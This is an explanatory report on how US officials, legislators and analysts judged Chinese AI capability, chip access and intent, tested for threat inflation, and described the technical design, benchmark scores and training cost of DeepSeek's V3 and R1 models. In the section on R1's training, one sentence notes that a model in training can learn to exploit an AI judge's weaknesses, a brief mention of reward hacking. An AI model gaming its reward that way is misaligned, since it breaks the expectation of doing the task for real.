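# US assessments of Chinese AI capabilities and intentions, and the DeepSeek shock

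## Who assesses Chinese AI, and what they try to measure

US assessments of Chinese artificial intelligence are judgements by American officials, legislators, analysts and companies about how good China's AI systems are, how many advanced chips China can use, and what its government wants from the technology. They inform US rules on chip sales and the wider debate over whether the two countries are in a race. They came under unusual scrutiny in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which many people read as proof that earlier estimates had been wrong. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that some experts gave the United States a lead of three years or more in late 2022. After R1, people put the lead at months, and after two Chinese releases in July 2026, some put it at weeks.

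### Models, compute and distillation

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that produce text or code by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. A model's abilities depend on its parameters, the numerical values set during training. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training, and then refine it in post-training so that it follows instructions and behaves as they intend. Running the finished model to answer a request is called inference.

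Training and inference both use compute, the processing power supplied mainly by specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Models tend to improve with more compute, data or parameters, which is why much of the debate about China is about chips. A company with few chips must also divide them between training its next model and serving the users of its current one. Reasoning models make that choice harder because they work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more compute at inference.

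A frontier model is one of the most capable models publicly released at a given date, so the term excludes models that companies have built but not released. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer's service. The capability lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. Analysts usually estimate it from benchmarks, which are standardised tests of skills such as coding or mathematics. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) warns that benchmarks often overstate performance, especially when they are narrow or easy to game.

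Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and trains the student to reproduce its answers, which takes much less compute than training the teacher did. The student usually remains weaker than the teacher. The Commission's glossary traces the idea to 2006 and the name to 2015, and companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over distillation without permission, which American companies call an "adversarial distillation attack", a term the Commission notes they coined.

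Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. People use the term loosely, and Chinese and American usage differ. Many American developers expect to reach AGI mainly through more powerful language models. The Commission's staff have found that some Chinese scientists see another possible route in "embodied" AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and vehicles.

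### The Chinese developers and the chip rules

Five Chinese companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a hedge fund, publishes its models with open weights. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family of models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that other developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models from Qwen by early 2026. Alibaba also owns the *South China Morning Post*, which published Chow's article. Moonshot AI is a start-up known for its Kimi models. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company had released its weights, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing body, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major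 Chinese AI developer to list its shares. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, develops its own models and is among the largest Chinese buyers of computing power.

All five work under US export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip rule covered only products that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the American designer of the leading AI chips, then held at least 90 percent of the Chinese market, according to Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution. To keep selling there, Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 chip with the same computing speed but a slower connection between chips, which put it below the second limit. In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on connections and relied instead on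 total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the data it handles in each operation, and on performance density, which relates that figure to the chip's area. The new rule covered the H800. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a small fraction of the H100's computing speed but more memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. The US government changed the chip rules again in 2025 and 2026.

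### The assessing bodies

Congress requires the US intelligence agencies to publish an Annual Threat Assessment. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) covers topics from fentanyl to nuclear weapons and gives AI about a page. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor" and judge that it aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. They mention its talent, data and government funding, but publish no estimate of its capability lag and no count of its chips. Policymakers can ask for more in a classified setting, but outside readers can't see most of the evidence behind the judgement.

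The Pentagon has reported to Congress on China's military every year for a quarter of a century, and it looks at AI mainly for its military uses. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) says that Chinese language models narrowed the gap with American ones during 2024, while China remained behind the West in the most advanced GPUs. The report came out just before Christmas 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Congress therefore received this account of 2024 about eleven months after R1, which is a long time in AI.

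CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, differs from the other assessors because its staff run the models and measure them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its first published evaluation of DeepSeek, which NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluation still had a political side. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the Trump administration had ordered the comparison, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the president's AI Action Plan when he announced the results. An administration can benefit from either result, since it can cite a narrow gap with China to justify controls and spending, or an American lead as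 its own success.

One of Congress's own two bodies is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which it created in October 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. The commission holds hearings, publishes staff research such as Luong's paper, and issues a yearly volume. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI "from Wafer to Weights". Because the commission's mandate is to look for security implications, its chapters are likely to cover Chinese technologies that have them.

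The House Select Committee on China is made up of elected members, and its investigations lead directly to legislation. Its *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) describes how Chinese firms obtain chips, tools and model capabilities, and follows the findings with bills for Congress to pass. The members were building a case for tighter controls, so the evidence they selected is likely to support that case. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and the committee has collected a good deal of detail on smuggling and legal chip purchases.

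Think tanks supply much of the analysis and many of the witnesses. They disagree with one another, sometimes at the same hearing. Some of their experts acknowledge the limits of their knowledge. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow in July 2026.

AI and chip companies hold evidence that no one else has, and they have money at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see suspicious traffic on their own systems, but they also compete with the Chinese firms they accuse. Nvidia, by contrast, has an interest in selling chips to China. When Washington began to require licences for the H20 chip in 2025, the change could have cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*.

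These bodies also draw on one another, so several reports that agree may rest on one original observation. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified to the Select Committee about Chinese AI. His references included a letter from OpenAI to the committee, publications by Google and Anthropic, and the committee's own 2025 conclusion about DeepSeek.

### Three questions that need separate answers

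The phrase "China's AI threat" can cover three separate questions: how good Chinese models are, how much compute China has and what its government wants. Chan addressed all three at the hearing where Mahmood also testified. He put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. He described Chinese developers as constrained in compute, partly by export controls and partly by a shortage of capital. Alibaba, for example, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan also argued that Chinese policymakers want, rather than AGI, a general-purpose technology that will raise productivity in factories, hospitals and laboratories.

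Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later model from the same company, and estimated that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Even if that figure is exactly right, it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek has or what Beijing wants. The company could have reached the same test score by using a few chips very efficiently, using many smuggled chips, renting chips abroad, or saving compute by distilling an American model. Beijing might be content with a model eight months behind if it mostly wants cheap software for industry, or it might be set on AGI but lack the chips to do better.

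A shortage of chips does not determine how good China's models are. The House Select Committee on China, a critic of Chinese industry, concluded that the constraints had "shaped" China's progress in models without stopping it, by pushing companies towards designs that use less compute. The intelligence agencies say China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, but this could mean leading in invention or in use, and doesn't necessarily mean trying to build AGI first.

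"China's compute" might refer to the chips inside the country or to all the chips that Chinese companies can use, which is a larger number. The committee cites reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a partner in Malaysia, which a count of chips inside China would miss. Asking what China wants assumes that it has a single goal. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, even though he sees other priorities among the officials who govern them.

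### How to test for threat inflation

Threat inflation means overstating a rival's capability or hostile intent relative to the available evidence. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, applied the term to the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. Scholars of American foreign policy still disagree about the causes. A book by the political scientist Trevor Thrall compares explanations based on realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism (roughly, the influence of shared ideas and identities). An essay from the Cato Institute describes a common view that officials simply misperceive the danger, and that better intelligence and analysis would correct the mistake.

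It is easy to accuse someone of inflating a claim, so the term needs a test. The one used here compares the claim first with what its author could have known at the time, and then with what later proved true. An analyst who reasons well from poor information may be wrong without having inflated anything. Someone who makes a claim on thin evidence has inflated it, even if it turns out to be true.

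In the summary of *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), released on April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on China called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee's press release of the same day, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped that qualification and said the report "reveals" the unlawful training. The evidence was the same in both documents, so even if the allegation is true, the press release expressed more confidence than the report.

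Assessments can also be too low. *DeepSeek Unmasked* opens with an American AI executive's complaint that people in the industry claim an 18-month lead when the real figure is "closer to three months". If the executive was right, the industry had been underrating China by more than a year. But the committee doesn't name the executive or give the basis for the number, so the first comparison is hard to apply. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that American overconfidence produces this sort of error, because people focus on the factors behind today's US lead and overlook the strengths that China may bring to bear as the technology changes. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) similarly accuses the intelligence agencies of understating cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan.

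Claims about capability are the easiest to check, because anyone with access to a model can test it and can soon compare forecasts with the next release. Chips are harder to count, particularly when their owners have reason to hide them. Claims about intent are the hardest to check, because a government can change its mind. If China never builds AGI, analysts still will not know from that whether its leaders once intended to.

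## What US officials and analysts claimed, and on what basis

In March 2021, nearly four years before R1, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described China as "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" in its *Final Report* (2021) to Congress, which had created the commission to study the technology. The commissioners also took seriously China's ambition to lead the world in AI within a decade, or by about 2030.

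The judgement came more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, when China's visible strengths were in fields such as facial and speech recognition. A country could be a peer in those fields without having a good language model, so the judgement is hard to compare with later ones. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission asked Congress to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. Some of the members' companies stood to win contracts if the government spent more on AI.

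The Pentagon gave an earlier date. Fox Business' *China prioritizing AI with goal of 'intelligentized warfare,' Pentagon warns* quotes a past edition of the department's report on China's military, in which officials called China "a global leader in AI technology" that aimed to overtake the West in AI research and development by 2025. This is a claim about China's aim, so it would still be true if China missed the date by a wide margin. The same kind of claim appears in later official assessments, which makes their accuracy difficult to judge.

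### From peer to laggard

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many experts moved to the opposite view. The estimate of three years or more that Chow recalls was based on the head start that ChatGPT gave the United States and the chip controls that Washington had introduced in October 2022. The German broadcaster DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) puts China's former lag at "up to five years". Both articles date from July 2026 and neither names the experts, so they may overstate how much experts agreed at the time.

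Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023 that "We're a couple years ahead of China" and "No way are we going to let them catch up." The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later quoted the speech. Her department ran the chip controls and had tightened them less than two months earlier, so her claim of a lead also promoted her own policy. She mentioned AI and chip design together and gave no separate figure for either. China was buying Nvidia's products, which made the American lead in chip design easy to demonstrate but didn't show how far behind Chinese models were. Taken as a forecast, her figure meant that Chinese developers would match the American models of December 2023 around the end of 2025.

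Less than three months later, on February 22, 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that AI specialists who worked closely with the Pentagon had told a government symposium that China had caught up, and had pulled ahead in some areas. They warned against overestimating the American advantage. Such specialists can expect more work if the Pentagon is worried. Their assessment differed from Raimondo's, but they may have been talking about different things, since neither side specified what it was comparing. China could lead in some military or surveillance uses of AI while its best language models trailed by a year or two.

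### Two insiders' estimates in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He based this on how fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency had grown between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), assuming that the growth would continue. He expected AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and produce superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

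Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese developers were behind but could compete once Beijing took AGI seriously. He argued that China might build power stations and data centres faster than the United States could, and that it was already making chips good enough to use in large numbers. He based this on China's public record in construction and chipmaking. He also thought China might steal the algorithms or finished models of American companies, whose security he considered very weak. He had worked at one of those companies. He did not show that Chinese leaders had decided to build AGI, but expected them to take it seriously later, as the models improved. By then he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to profit if investors came to share his expectations.

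OpenAI gave officials a much shorter estimate in private. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with the military and the intelligence agencies, described the briefing at a June 2025 conference, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, her team told senior officials, including some at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek "burst onto the scene" five months later, according to the newspaper.

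On that account the number was about right, but OpenAI had misjudged which competitor would catch up first. Mulligan said the company hadn't expected the first laboratory to replicate its reasoning breakthrough to be Chinese, and she called this a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government. The briefing's figure of four to six months covered all competitors, so it was not an estimate of how far behind China was. If OpenAI expected an American company to arrive first, it presumably placed the Chinese ones further back, though Mulligan did not say how much further.

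OpenAI had better evidence than most for such an estimate because it could compare an unreleased model with everything its rivals had published, though it couldn't see what they had not yet released. The account also comes from one company's representative, speaking months after the event about a prediction that had turned out well. OpenAI wanted the government as a customer and an ally, and a lead of a few months is useful for both purposes because it makes the company look like the best supplier and its position look fragile enough to need help.

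### The call for a Manhattan Project

On November 19, 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put AGI at the top of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress*. It urged Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the secret American effort that built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, to race to acquire AGI. The commissioners proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies the programme would need. According to MeriTalk, they defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Outperforming the best people at every task is a much stricter standard than most definitions of AGI set.

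The case for the programme rested on a rivalry across many technologies. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners wrote that Xi Jinping had recognised the benefits of seizing the "high ground" in innovation, and that China had "aggressively designed, implemented, and funded programs" to dominate future technologies. They listed AI beside quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. Their overall verdict, quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, was that the two countries were "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. At the commissioners' hearing on the subject in February 2024, a witness from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed Chinese AI investment and the institutions behind China's commercial AI development. The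 centre published the testimony as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*.

This is decent evidence that China wanted to lead in important technologies and was spending money on them, but it is little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. A government can subsidise AI in factories, hospitals and police stations for years without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything. Critics objected on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarised race with very little evidence that China was already in one. An order from the leadership to build AGI, a dedicated budget, or a large stock of chips reserved for one project would have been such evidence.

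One could defend the recommendation without that premise. If AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, a government that waits for proof of a rival programme may start too late. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, made a version of this argument when he told Reuters that countries which exploit rapid technological change first have often shifted the balance of power. The argument is reasonable about the stakes, but it would apply equally if China had no AGI programme. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, because the United States began it partly out of fear of a German bomb, and Allied investigators later found that Germany had not come close to building one.

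The commissioners vote on recommendations in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how they weighed any of this, although the commission told The Washington Times that there was no question AGI was at the top of its members' lists. The commission earns nothing from AI contracts, but Helberg, who co-chaired the February hearing, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

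DeepSeek's success seems to have confirmed the commissioners' view. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told an event in May 2025, "I think they're doing better than we think they are," and said he assumed the best was hidden (The Washington Times, 2025). Kuiken, now the commission's vice chair, was at least open about the assumption. But testing public Chinese models could not disprove it, because any weakness in them would be consistent with better models being hidden. American companies also keep stronger models to themselves, so hidden Chinese models would not by themselves mean a smaller gap.

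### How the intelligence agencies changed their wording

The Annual Threat Assessments can be compared more closely because the same agencies cover the same subject each year in a standard vocabulary. Under their published analytic standards, "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent and "probably" 55 to 80 percent. In the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly has a multifaceted, national-level strategy" to replace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". A year later, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

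The second version has no probability term. Readers of this kind of document normally take an unqualified sentence as a statement of fact, so the wording suggests that the agencies became slightly more confident. They may equally have been shortening the text, and they published nothing with either edition that would show which. The date needs no secret source, since Beijing publicly announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It is harder to judge whether that goal amounts to a plan to displace the United States in particular or just to become very good at AI. The agencies published their conclusion on this without their reasoning.

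Some of the other changes removed information. In a 2025 paragraph on Chinese chipmaking, the agencies credited China with progress on 7-nanometre chips, an advanced type, but judged that it would "face challenges" in making them well and in high volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the equipment that prints the finest patterns on chips. Readers could later check this claim about compute. In the AI section of the 2026 edition, the agencies explain why advanced chips matter and mention the American lead in designing them, but they do not assess how many China can make or how good they are.

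The agencies also stopped naming China's particular strengths in AI. In 2025 they called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance, and said that China's military "probably plans to use" language models to create fake news and imitate people online. In 2026 they wrote about China's adoption of AI "at scale", at home and abroad. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the newer assessment describes AI in strategic terms and omits disinformation. The agencies also moved AI from the chapter on China to one on technology, which also covers quantum computing. The 2026 assessment gives a broader account of why AI matters and makes fewer statements about China that could turn out to be wrong.

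The agencies did not say in either edition whether China would succeed. Recorded Future, a company that sells threat intelligence, addressed that question in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025). Its analysts put Chinese models "three to six months" behind American ones and thought China unlikely to pass the United States in a sustained way by 2030. They expected China to have trouble with computing, chip manufacturing and the spread of AI through its economy. Their forecast is consistent with the agencies' judgement two months earlier that China almost certainly had a plan to lead by 2030, since China could have such a plan and still be unlikely to carry it out.

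Intelligence agencies have an incentive to emphasize threats, since threats justify their budgets and the agencies are more likely to suffer for missing a danger than for exaggerating one. The 2026 assessment is also partly political, and the first paragraph of its foreword praises President Trump's border policy. On China, though, the administration had some reason to keep the tone calm, because it had just reached a trade agreement with Beijing. Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies say that China sees benefits in a stable economic relationship.

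### The Pentagon's account of 2024

The Pentagon, newly renamed the Department of War, sent Congress its latest report on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), just before Christmas 2025. In it, officials stated without qualification that China's progress on language models in 2024 "has narrowed the performance gap" with the United States. They gave no test scores and didn't say how long the gap was, so a reader can't tell whether it shrank from two years to one or from eight months to six.

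They were more specific about compute. They wrote that China's AI sector "remained constrained by its limited access" to high-performance AI chips in 2024, and described five ways Chinese organisations were trying to get around this. Developers were getting more out of weaker chips, stockpiling foreign ones and buying through shell companies. China was also investing in its own chip factories and recruiting people who could help it reverse-engineer foreign designs. The evidence includes a DeepSeek research paper from mid-2024 and figures for particular stockpiles, but they did not explain how officials arrived at those figures. Even so, this passage is closer to a checkable argument than anything in the threat assessments, and it links China's progress to its shortage of chips.

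The department was unimpressed by much of China's military AI. At the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024, Chinese manufacturers advertised AI for drone swarms and for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside fighter jets. Officials judged these features to be either "aspirational future-oriented claims" or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The advertised uncrewed systems generally still needed people to programme fixed targets beforehand or fly them remotely. But in the executive summary, the same officials wrote that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military technology, including AI. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the summary will get a stronger impression of Chinese military AI than the later pages support.

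DefenseScoop compared passages from this edition with the previous year's, and the differences suggest that the Pentagon had come to see more uses for language models. In the 2024 edition, officials discussed generative AI as a way to produce deepfakes and other propaganda. Chinese military researchers had complained that they lacked staff with the language skills to write convincing foreign content, and the new tools might fill that gap. A year later, officials still mentioned propaganda, but they put coding for cyber operations and support for military decisions ahead of it. They also compared US and Chinese models directly.

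The Pentagon had its own AI programme to justify. That same month it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its workforce, and a narrowing gap with China is a good argument for buying them. Its leaders also wanted to show that relations with Beijing were improving. They wrote in the preface that the United States did not seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China", which suggests that the document was not meant only to alarm Congress.

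The table sorts the main claims by subject. Several speakers appear more than once because they made different kinds of claims in the same document.

| Subject | Who and when | Claim and any date | Basis given | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | China a peer in many areas | Broad view of AI before ChatGPT | Members' companies sell to government |
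| Capability | Experts after ChatGPT, in Chow and DW | China three to five years behind | ChatGPT's head start and chip controls | Unclear, as the experts are unnamed |
| Capability | Raimondo, December 2023, in Atlantic Council | US "a couple years ahead" | None in the quoted remarks | Her department ran the chip controls |
| Capability | OpenAI, 2024, in The Washington Times | All competitors four to six months behind | Its own unreleased model | Government business and support |
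| Capability | Recorded Future, May 2025 | China three to six months behind; lasting lead by 2030 unlikely | Weaknesses in chips, computing and adoption | Sells threat intelligence |
| Capability | Department of War, December 2025 | Gap narrowed during 2024 | Progress on language models, without scores | Its own AI purchases |
| Compute | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | China could compete with the US on power and chips | Record in construction and chipmaking | AGI investment firm |
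| Compute | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, March 2025 | Good 7-nanometre chips hard to make in volume | Lack of the best lithography tools | Budgets; blame for missed threats |
| Compute | Department of War, December 2025 | Access to AI chips limited in 2024 | Stockpiles, shell companies, a DeepSeek paper | Its own AI purchases |
| Intention | Earlier Pentagon edition, in Fox Business | Aim to overtake the West in AI research by 2025 | China's national priorities | Defence budgets |
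| Intention | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | US should race to AGI; no date | China's broad technology programmes | One member advised Palantir's chief |
| Intention | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, March 2025 | "Almost certainly" a strategy to displace the US by 2030 | None published | Budgets; blame for missed threats |
| Intention | U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | "Aims to" displace the US by 2030 | None published | Budgets; blame for missed threats |

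## What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek published two models within about a month, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, each with a technical paper. The papers are DeepSeek's own account of its work, and the company had an interest in looking efficient. But it released the models' weights and described the training in enough detail for outsiders to check whether its numbers were consistent.

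DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the US restricted them, and spun off DeepSeek in May 2023. Outside investors showed little interest in a company without a business model, so High-Flyer funded it. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees, all recruited in China, and it still shared chips and staff with its parent. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us." He said the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

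V3 is a general-purpose language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presented it as the strongest open-weight model available and roughly equal to two leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 is a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The public paid far more attention to R1, but most of the engineering that saved compute went into V3.

### How V3 saved compute

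An ordinary, or "dense", language model uses all its parameters to process each token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the eight it scores highest. One more expert in each of these layers processes every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, for each token. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, is dense and uses all 405 billion.

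The design is hard to train. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small number to each expert's score. After each training step, that number was lowered if the expert had received too many tokens and raised if it had received too few.

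Traffic between chips was a bigger problem. The experts in each layer were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly moved between chips, which at first spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek was using the H800, a chip whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the first US export rules. The engineers limited each token to four servers, arranged the work so that chips could send data while they calculated, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper from the company, describes how it fitted each design decision to the limits of its hardware.

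DeepSeek also compressed the memory that the model uses for attention, the mechanism that relates each new token to the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, a model stores two sets of numbers, the keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer, so this memory grows with the text. V3 stores a short summary of them and reconstructs the rest when needed. With the dimensions in the technical report, standard attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, while V3 stores 576, a reduction of about 98 percent. Patel and colleagues give a figure of about 93 percent; the result depends on which older design is used for comparison. The compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run, which also helped with R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write an enormous number of trial answers.

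The third saving came from low-precision training. Developers commonly trained models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with eight bits, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. The danger is rounding error, because one unusually large value can force all the others onto a coarse scale. DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision, and left the most sensitive parts of the model in the older formats. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of that from 16-bit training.

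Little of this was new in January 2025. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts in language models to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that the French company Mistral released such a model in January 2024. DeepSeek introduced its compressed attention in V2, released in May 2024. The company described V3 as the first proof that eight-bit training works at very large scale, but Patel and colleagues say that leading American laboratories had been training with eight bits for some time. An analyst who followed DeepSeek's papers in 2024 could have expected the company to release a strong, cheap model, though perhaps not one this good.

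### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good results instead of showing it examples to copy. The questions came from mathematics, coding, science and logic, and a simple program checked the answers, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running the model's code against a set of tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably check them automatically. It also avoided using another AI model to judge reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

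As the company explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for using the required format. The training program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward (not counting the reward for format) is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program adjusts the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. An older method trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, which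 saves the cost of the second model.

If all 16 answers are wrong, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore has to be right some of the time, which is one reason R1 depended on V3.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait" and "mistake" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. The model may have learned some of this from V3's pre-training text, which DeepSeek acknowledges contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

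R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples before another round of reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 examples of reasoning, keeping only correct answers, and combined them with 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation. DeepSeek trained the base model on this collection and finished with a shorter round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

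### R1 beside OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The table gives DeepSeek's published scores for R1 and the December 2024 version of o1. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Coding problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
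| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| DROP | Reasoning about a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and OpenAI's model each lead on five tests, and several of the differences are too small to matter. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so R1's advantage there is less than one question. OpenAI's model is clearly better at recalling facts and editing code.

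DeepSeek ran the tests of R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. It removed text that matched test questions from its training data, but acknowledges that the filter would miss a reworded question. o1 is ahead on half of the tests in DeepSeek's table, so Patel and colleagues go too far when they accuse the company of omitting benchmarks on which R1 didn't lead. Some outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model on January 24, after the site adjusted for differences in style.

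R1 therefore came close to o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI was selling, four months after OpenAI previewed it. OpenAI had already built o1's successor, o3, and published results for it. Patel and colleagues considered o3 significantly more capable than either R1 or o1.

### What the $5.6 million bought

In its technical report, DeepSeek counted 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) for V3's pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the company calculated a cost of $5.576 million.

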